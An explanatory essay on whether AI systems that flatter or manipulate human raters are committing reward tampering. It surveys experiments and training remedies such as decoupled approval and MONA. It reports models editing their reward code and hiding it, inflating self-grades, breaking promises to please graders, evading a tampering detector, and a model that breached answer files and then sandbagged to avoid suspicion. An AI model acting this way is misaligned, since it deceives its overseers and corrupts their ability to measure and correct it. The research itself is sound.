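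Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Part of the trouble was that users' approval had helped both to train the model and to check it. If users click thumbs-up for flattery during training, users in a trial will probably like the flattery too.

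OpenAI's account is evidence about real raters on a larger scale than any laboratory study can match, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't report the separate effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The ratings used in training must have come from conversations with earlier versions, so the updated model can't have earned its reward by changing the people who gave them. It most likely exploited a liking for agreement that users already had. We don't know whether a few days of flattery changed anyone's later ratings. Google DeepMind's 2026 study of harmful manipulation did measure changes in real people's beliefs, but it didn't train the model on their approval.

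### From flattery to editing the reward

The best-known experiment on the second question is in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). Researchers trained a language model in a series of settings, each rewarding a worse kind of cheating than the one before. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The researchers then observed the model, without training it, in a final setting where it had access to a version of its own training code and could edit the part that computed its reward.

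The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is below 0.003% with about 95% confidence. The series of settings therefore raised the rate at least forty-fold, though it remained low.

The conditions favored tampering. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a hidden space to plan in. Anthropic did not claim that the models it had released at the time would tamper in realistic use.

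Anthropic reports that models that had learned sycophancy were more likely to alter the checklist, and models that had learned to alter the checklist were more likely to edit the reward. Falsifying a record came between flattering a person and rewriting code, so the experiment did not show a direct jump from one to the other. Altering the checklist has something in common with both, since it changes a file in a way that misleads whoever reads it.

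The stronger evidence for a link between sycophancy and interference with code came when the researchers trained the model to stop being sycophantic. It then edited its reward far less often, though still more often than a model that had never been through the series. General training to be helpful, honest and harmless had no significant effect on the rate.

There are at least two explanations for this result. The model may have learned that influencing a user's opinion and editing code are both ways to get the same reward, as the thesis claims. Or it may have learned something vaguer, such as that cheating is acceptable here. A student who starts by flattering teachers and later alters grades in the school's computer may have picked up a general disregard for rules, and that wouldn't make flattery a kind of computer intrusion. The result therefore shows a connection between two habits in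 one model, which is weaker than showing that the two acts are of the same kind. To separate the explanations, one could train one model only to flatter and another only to cheat a mechanical check, then see which edits its reward more often.

Anthropic distinguishes sycophancy from reward tampering. It treats sycophancy as specification gaming, which it defines as satisfying the letter of the training but not the spirit, and says that flattery might not be particularly worrying in itself. It calls reward tampering "a specific, more troubling form" of specification gaming, and compares it to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Anthropic's experiment is the one most often cited for continuity between flattery and tampering, but its researchers used the word "tampering" only for cases involving code and thought it much more serious than flattery.

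### How a rare act becomes a common one

A rate of 0.14% might seem too low to matter, but training multiplies whatever earns reward. *Trait hitchhiking* is a name for one way this happens. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is from one round to the next is

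$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, $w$ is the answer's reward, and a bar marks an average. Take a reward that checks only whether answers are correct. Say that 20% of answers contain flattery, and that 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the plain ones. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52 and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.52 × 0.2 = 0.016. If training reproduces answers in proportion to their reward, the share with flattery rises by 0.016/0.52, from 20% to about 23%. Nobody had to like the flattery.

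In a simulation with a simple policy, a trait that the reward ignored became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with poor quality. Sycophancy in a trained model therefore does not prove that raters rewarded sycophancy. It may have been correlated with something else they liked, or have been present before training on feedback began.

However, training can't make a trait more common if no action displays it, which is why Anthropic's 45 trials matter. If Anthropic had also trained the model in the last setting, and an edited reward had been worth twice the ordinary one, the odds of tampering would have doubled each round under the same simple assumption. Starting from 45 in 32,768, tampering would have been more common than honest work after ten rounds.

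Something like this does happen when the opportunity is easy to find. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two small models complete a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure. The paper also proves that if a perfect grade is always available, and honest work earns at most $r$ on average, then claiming a perfect grade beats honest work by at least $1 - r$ at any step, however much weight the system gives to the future.

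When the models graded their own one-sentence summaries and those grades set the reward, the grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was still about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on the reward, so the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. On film reviews that were clearly positive or negative, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grades set the reward. One of the models, Mistral-7B, kept doing arithmetic fairly well while it inflated its grades, so a system can cheat on the measurement and still do the task.

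No rater was present to be changed, deceived or exploited, and of the four test cases, the inflated grade most resembles the edited score. The study is relevant to human raters mainly because inflation was worst on tasks where quality is hard to pin down, which are the tasks for which developers most need a person's judgment. Other researchers have since found that the pattern isn't limited to self-grading. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models trained in four kinds of environment with a loophole, including one for reward tampering and one for self-evaluation, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

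### Siding with the grader

By 2026 companies were training models heavily on tasks that a program can score, such as code that has to pass tests. Questions about the rater therefore became partly questions about the *grader*, the automated process that assigns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do what they believe the grader rewards, even if users or developers want something else.

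Telling a model what its grader likes is unreliable, because the model may treat the statement as a test. The researchers instead generated thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbook pages. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the model serves users, the copy trained on the first set should write loops and the other copy should write comprehensions. If it serves the grader, the results should be reversed. The two preferences have to conflict, because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

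They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model tended to side with the grader more at later stages. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
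|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The last column divides the odds of breaking the promise under one belief by the odds under the other. A belief about the grader doubled the odds early in training and multiplied them by nearly seventy later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, reports the same effect in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

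The late model gave the grader what it expected the grader to reward, and let down the supervisor, who didn't set the reward. It didn't corrupt anyone's judgment, so this is evidence about motive rather than tampering. A model this focused on the grader's verdict would have reason to influence the grader if it could, whether the grader is a program or a person. But Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency may depend on the setting. A model might reason about graders when it writes code and rely on simple habits of pleasing people when it chats, in which case evidence from one setting would tell us little about the other.

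They did find that learning to cheat on code makes a model more responsive to what is rewarded in general. Other researchers had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader on its coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Anthropic's experiment had examined carryover in the opposite direction, from pleasing a user toward interfering with code.

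The o3 result may not generalize to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) ran a version of the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatic scores, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that such training doesn't always make a model side with its grader.

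Such differences may arise from how varied the training is. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that variety matters. In a narrow set of tasks, a specific habit can earn as much reward as thinking about the reward does, but working out what each grader wants is a single strategy that keeps earning reward across many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, restates arguments of this kind in terms of quantities that can be measured during training. It also predicts that greater variety favors seeking reward when the amount of computing stays fixed. The framework describes how any trait spreads, so it applies both to flattering a rater and to editing a file, but whether the two spread together in a given model still has to be measured.

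One recent case combines both kinds of act. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which describes how the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". After breaching the machinery to get the answers, the model made its result look ordinary to whoever might read it, which helped only because a person might have noticed the breach.

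## Whether remedies for tampering with code work for people

Researchers have designed several training methods that remove a system's incentive to change its reward process, and have tested them mostly on programs and simulated sensors. If, as the thesis holds, drugging a rater is the same kind of act as editing a stored score, a method that removes the incentive for one should also remove it for the other. A failure with people counts against the thesis only if no sensor or program could cause the same failure, because otherwise people are just a harder version of the same problem.

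### Judging plans by today's reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner values a plan by the rewards it will receive, including rewards from a reward function it has altered along the way. *Current-reward-function optimization* instead scores the whole plan with the reward function in place before the plan begins. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

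The agent simulates where each plan would lead, applies the current function to every simulated state, adds up the results and takes the first action of the best plan. With $S_k$ for the state at step $k$, $m$ for the last step and $\Theta_k$ for the reward parameters at step $k$, the two ways of valuing a plan at time $t$ are

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\, \Theta_k) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\, \Theta_t)$$

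In the grid of rocks and diamonds, flipping the rock tile let an ordinary agent earn 3 points per step for one diamond and two rocks. The current reward function still scores that arrangement at −1 and the diamond alone at 1, so an agent judged by that function gains nothing by flipping the tile.

For this to work, the agent must be able to apply the reward function to states that haven't happened. If it only learns to predict rewards from experience, then after stepping on the tile by accident a few times, it will learn that the tile leads to high rewards and plan to step on it again.

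The agent must also plan as if its reward function will never change. Otherwise it has a reason to protect its current function, because a different one would change its later actions. Everitt and Hutter imagine a grid in which an expert and a fool chase the agent to give it feedback. An agent that foresees changes runs from both, and once one catches it, it runs only from the other. An agent that ignores future changes runs from neither, but it will also walk across the reward tiles if they lie on its shortest path.

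If a human rater took the reward function's place, the rater would have to judge thousands of imagined futures before the assistant acts. A program can do this because anyone can copy it and run the copy on as many inputs as they like without changing the original. Raters cannot be copied. They also tire, and asking them about an imagined future can change their minds about the real one.

The nearest thing to a copy of a rater is a reward model trained on the rater's past verdicts. If developers freeze this model before the assistant makes its plans, and the model detects that the fix is broken, it will still give a low score to a future in which the rater has drunk the drugged coffee and loves the fix. Everitt and Hutter argue more generally that an agent has no incentive to tamper with feedback if it plans using what it has inferred from feedback so far and ignores the effect of future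 feedback. The same method therefore removes the incentive both to drug the rater and to edit the score, as the thesis predicts.

The assistant can still game the frozen model's mistakes, as it could with a poor copy of a program.

### When a changed mind changes the world

Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward function is "private to the agent", so that it influences the world only through what the agent does. Flipping a reward parameter then changes the scores and the agent's later choices, but nothing else. This assumption fails for human raters, because changing a rater's mind can also affect what they tell colleagues, which budgets they approve and which code they allow to go live.

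Suppose an assistant chooses plans using a frozen reward model that gives 1 point per working bug fix, and its human rater also decides how much computing time it gets. With its current allowance, it will fix 10 bugs this week. If it gives up one fix to convince the rater that it never makes mistakes, the rater will double its allowance and it will fix 19. The frozen model scores the dishonest plan higher, so the assistant still has a reason to deceive the rater, even though the rater's later verdicts don't affect the score.

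This example doesn't count against the thesis. The assistant is using the rater's control over the computers, and it gets its reward for bugs it really fixed, so the measurement is sound. A machine such as a thermometer that supplies the reward and also switches on the heating could cause the same problem. Everitt and Hutter mention a software-only case in which other programs can read an agent's reward function, so changing it may help the agent make good contracts with them. But the assistant example does show that removing every incentive to tamper with ratings leaves some incentives to manipulate raters.

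### Learning what the rater wants

Another approach treats what the user wants as a hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines what such learning needs. Let $h$ be the history of everything the agent has done and observed, $\mu$ a possible environment and $R$ a possible reward function. The learning is *uninfluenceable* if

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

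The environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in.

In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

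A process can also fall in between, *unriggable* but still open to influence. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, choosing which parent to ask doesn't change the odds, but it can change the answer. The researcher Ryan Carey, in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), relates this to the difference between average and individual effects in a trial, since an unriggable process rules out an effect on average while an uninfluenceable one rules it out in every case. Another example from *Pitfalls* shows why this difference matters. A coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can secretly swap which side's victory it gets rewarded for. The odds that it is rewarded for a white victory stay at 50%, but the agent swaps every time because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

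The method also works surprisingly well for a drugged rater. Suppose an assistant thinks it 50% likely that its user likes terse code. A user who likes it gives it a 5 in 80% of cases, and a user who doesn't gives it a 5 in 20%. After a 5, the assistant should be 80% sure that the user likes terse code, and after a lower score 20% sure. Since the two results are equally likely in advance, asking for a rating leaves its average estimate at 50%. If the assistant drugs the user, it gets a 5 whether or not the user likes terse code, so Bayes' rule leaves the estimate at 50%. Drugging the user therefore doesn't raise the average estimate, and it stops the assistant from learning what the user likes. A stored 5 that the assistant typed in itself is not evidence either, for the same reason.

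These remedies depend on the assistant knowing how drugs and edits affect scores. If its model of the user leaves out the drug, it treats the guaranteed 5 as genuine and becomes 80% sure every time. Everitt and Hutter point out that the designers have to supply this part of the model, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn from data how feedback relates to it. Designers often assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has corrupted. People are the harder case because the ways to sway a person are harder to list than the ways to edit a file, but leaving one out of the model leads to the same mistake in both cases.

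An agent that treats feedback as evidence may also want more and better evidence. Everitt and Hutter warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The same incentive leads a robot with a camera to wipe the lens. Because interrogation may make the observed reward more accurate, it wrongs the rater but is not tampering, as with secretly giving the rater a stimulant that sharpens their judgment. The risk of interrogation is an objection to using the method on people without other safeguards, but it doesn't weaken the thesis that manipulating overseers counts as tampering.

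*Pitfalls* also warns that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Developers who collect new ratings every few weeks do so largely because they couldn't work everything out in advance.

### What the rater would have said

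Designers can also make any learning process uninfluenceable by using feedback from a situation the agent didn't affect. *Pitfalls* gives the example of an agent told to maximize whatever reward function somebody *will* write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if the instruction instead refers to what somebody *would have written* had the agent never been switched on.

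The designers choose a safe policy, and the agent predicts what feedback people would have given if it had followed that policy. The agent then acts to maximize the reward function that the predicted feedback supports. The researchers tried this on the career example in a small grid. The safe policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step.

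| What the parents would say | Agent | Reward it credits itself with | Reward by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ordinary | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Counterfactual | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ordinary | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | Counterfactual | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Ordinary | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them and went for the money, because it could count half the banker's reward as long as the question went unanswered. When the answers were random, it asked the father because he stood closer. The counterfactual agent did neither, and when it already knew the mother's answer, it didn't walk over to ask.

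When an agent edits a score, the counterfactual is easy to work out, because without the edit the file would contain a 2. For a human rater, the agent has to predict how the person's views would have developed in a conversation that never took place. Everitt and Hutter note that such predictions are learnable if the same stable mechanisms operate in both the real and the imagined situation. An engineer can reset a sensor and run it again under the other condition, but a rater can't be reset, so developers would have to compare different people and hope that they respond alike. Medical researchers routinely make such comparisons, but they use large samples and test one treatment at a time.

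The choice of safe policy also affects how the remedy treats honest explanations. If the policy is to submit the code without explanation, the imagined rater gives the unfamiliar fix a 2, and explaining it doesn't raise the reward. If the policy includes an explanation, someone has to write or approve a good one in advance for every task, which is a large part of the work the assistant was meant to do. Machines present the same problem to some extent, since the remedy also ignores a technician's useful recalibration if it wouldn't have happened under the safe policy.

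### Asking about one action while taking another

In *decoupled approval*, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy at each step. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the answer, and $a$ gets no credit for whatever it did to the supervisor. The method doesn't need a copy of the supervisor or a model of the supervisor's mind.

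*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* proves that this works if corruption adds the same amount to the answer whatever the question was. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's true approval of $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ for the corruption in the state $s'$ that the action $a$ brings about. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

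where $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The last term can split into two factors because the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently. Its second factor is always zero, since probabilities have to sum to 1 and can't all rise together. The corruption drops out.

The proof does not assume that the supervisor is a machine. Suppose a sober rater would give an honest report 4 points and drugging the rater's coffee 1 point. The drug adds 5 points to any answer, on a scale with no upper limit. If the assistant is rated on what it just did, the honest report earns 4 points and drugging earns 1 + 5 = 6. Under decoupled approval, with each action equally likely, the rater is drugged for half of the answers, whichever action the question is about. Ratings then average 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 for the honest report and 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for drugging. The honest report leads by 3 points,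 as it would with a sober rater.

The researchers tested the method in the simulated world where pairs of blocks store the reward. The agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could unlock a room containing a large apple worth 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
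| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward from a channel it couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging by the last row, 6% is roughly the rate of accidental bumps. The detector had recognized an ordinary tampering agent almost perfectly, but the agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The figures for the approval methods come from the versions that use the update above. With another learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. A neural network trained beforehand supplied the approval, so the experiment tested changes to blocks and had no rater whose opinion could change.

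Talking to a real rater easily breaks the proof's assumption. The paper calls an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback specifically for questions about that same action. Arguments often do this. Suppose a rater would give 4 points for running the tests and 1 point for skipping them and arguing that tests are a waste of time. Hearing the argument raises the rater's score for skipping and arguing by 4 points, to 5, and changes no other score. If the assistant makes the argument a fraction $p$ of the time, the rater's average score for doing so is $1 + 4p$. This is lower than the score for running the tests until $p$ reaches 0.75, and above that point training increasingly favors the argument. The example fits the researchers' suspicion that some guarantee may survive if self-aggrandizing actions remain rare.

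A program can also be self-aggrandizing. For example, a script could rewrite only the ratings of scripts like itself. But when an agent knocks blocks out of place, it usually distorts every reading alike, whereas persuasion usually changes a person's view of something in particular. The assumption that tampering is not self-aggrandizing is therefore more realistic for hardware than for people. Decoupling is also harder for people, because a rater has to judge an action without seeing what would have come of it.

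### Rewarding one step at a time

Influencing a rater often increases reward later, when the rater judges the next piece of work. Process-based feedback removes that benefit by having people rate each step by itself. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies this to an assistant that might steer users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The assistant could still shift those preferences, but the higher ratings it got later would not increase the reward for the action that caused the shift.

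Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding correct final answers with teaching every step in school mathematics. Without a reward model, the two approaches produced wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the other model. One correct answer, to a problem about face masks, relied on the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues caution that bad steps rarely help produce the right answer in mathematics, whereas manipulation may well raise reported satisfaction. The experiments therefore support the concern about rewarding outcomes, but don't test the argument about users' preferences.

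Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the idea into a training method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still take actions with distant benefits, provided that the overseer can see the point of them in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

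In the experiment closest to influencing a rater, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote the program. Another model judged whether the tests were correct but ignored whether they covered the whole task. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on a thorough set of hidden tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower observed reward but better programs. In a simpler grid environment, an agent that planned far enough ahead pushed a block in front of a camera so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent didn't.

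A multi-step attempt to lower a rater's standards fails in the same way. Suppose an honest note earns 4 points and so does each of the next five fixes, for a total of 24. A lecture on why tests are useless annoys the rater and earns only 3, but the rater then gives each of the next five fixes 5 points, which brings the total to 28. Ordinary training on these totals favors the lecture, while MONA favors the note because it compares 4 with 3.

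A false assurance takes effect within a single step. The broken fix gets a 5 with the lie and a 2 without it, so MONA favors the lie. Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well, and that their method doesn't solve sycophancy. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer decides is otherwise sensible, but they expect it to make such one-step tricks more likely.

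Letting raters wait to see how things turn out brings back the multi-step tricks. In another experiment, one model summarized loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model then decided on the loan. The data was constructed so that nationality predicted the right decision. When the approval for a summary depended on the second model's decision, the first model learned to sway it by hinting at nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should rest on whether a plan seems good, whatever it later leads to. Developers can keep outcomes from a program by leaving them out of its input, but a person who saw last week's release fail will remember it when judging this week's.

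One-step tampering also defeats the method with machines. In the world of blocks, agents trained on approval of their own actions seldom went out of their way to tamper, but they often threw a block they came across on the way to the apples. The layout determined whether those agents had a chance to tamper on their direct route, while an assistant whose work ends with a message to its rater has that chance every time. This difference in frequency is what one would expect if people are a more exposed part of the same reward process.

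### When the target itself moves

These methods all rely on something the agent's actions don't change, such as the current reward function, a fact about the environment or the supervisor's true approval. A paid rater's task usually includes something like this. For example, whether a program runs doesn't depend on what anyone has told the rater.

An agent that influences an end user's wishes may be changing what it is supposed to serve. Kumar and colleagues address this by defining a personal assistant's true reward as the user's satisfaction according to "their idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". This makes the user comparable to their blocks, but because the definition already relies on the idea of manipulation, it can't be used to determine which changes of mind are manipulation.

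This difference does count against the thesis. Engineers can tell recalibration from damage by comparing a sensor with a reference, but for a user's preferences there may be no reference apart from the user. An assistant that plans by the user's current preferences gets no reward for changing them, for better or worse. That protects the user from a month of slanted arguments against testing, but it also gives the assistant no reason to teach a good programming course.
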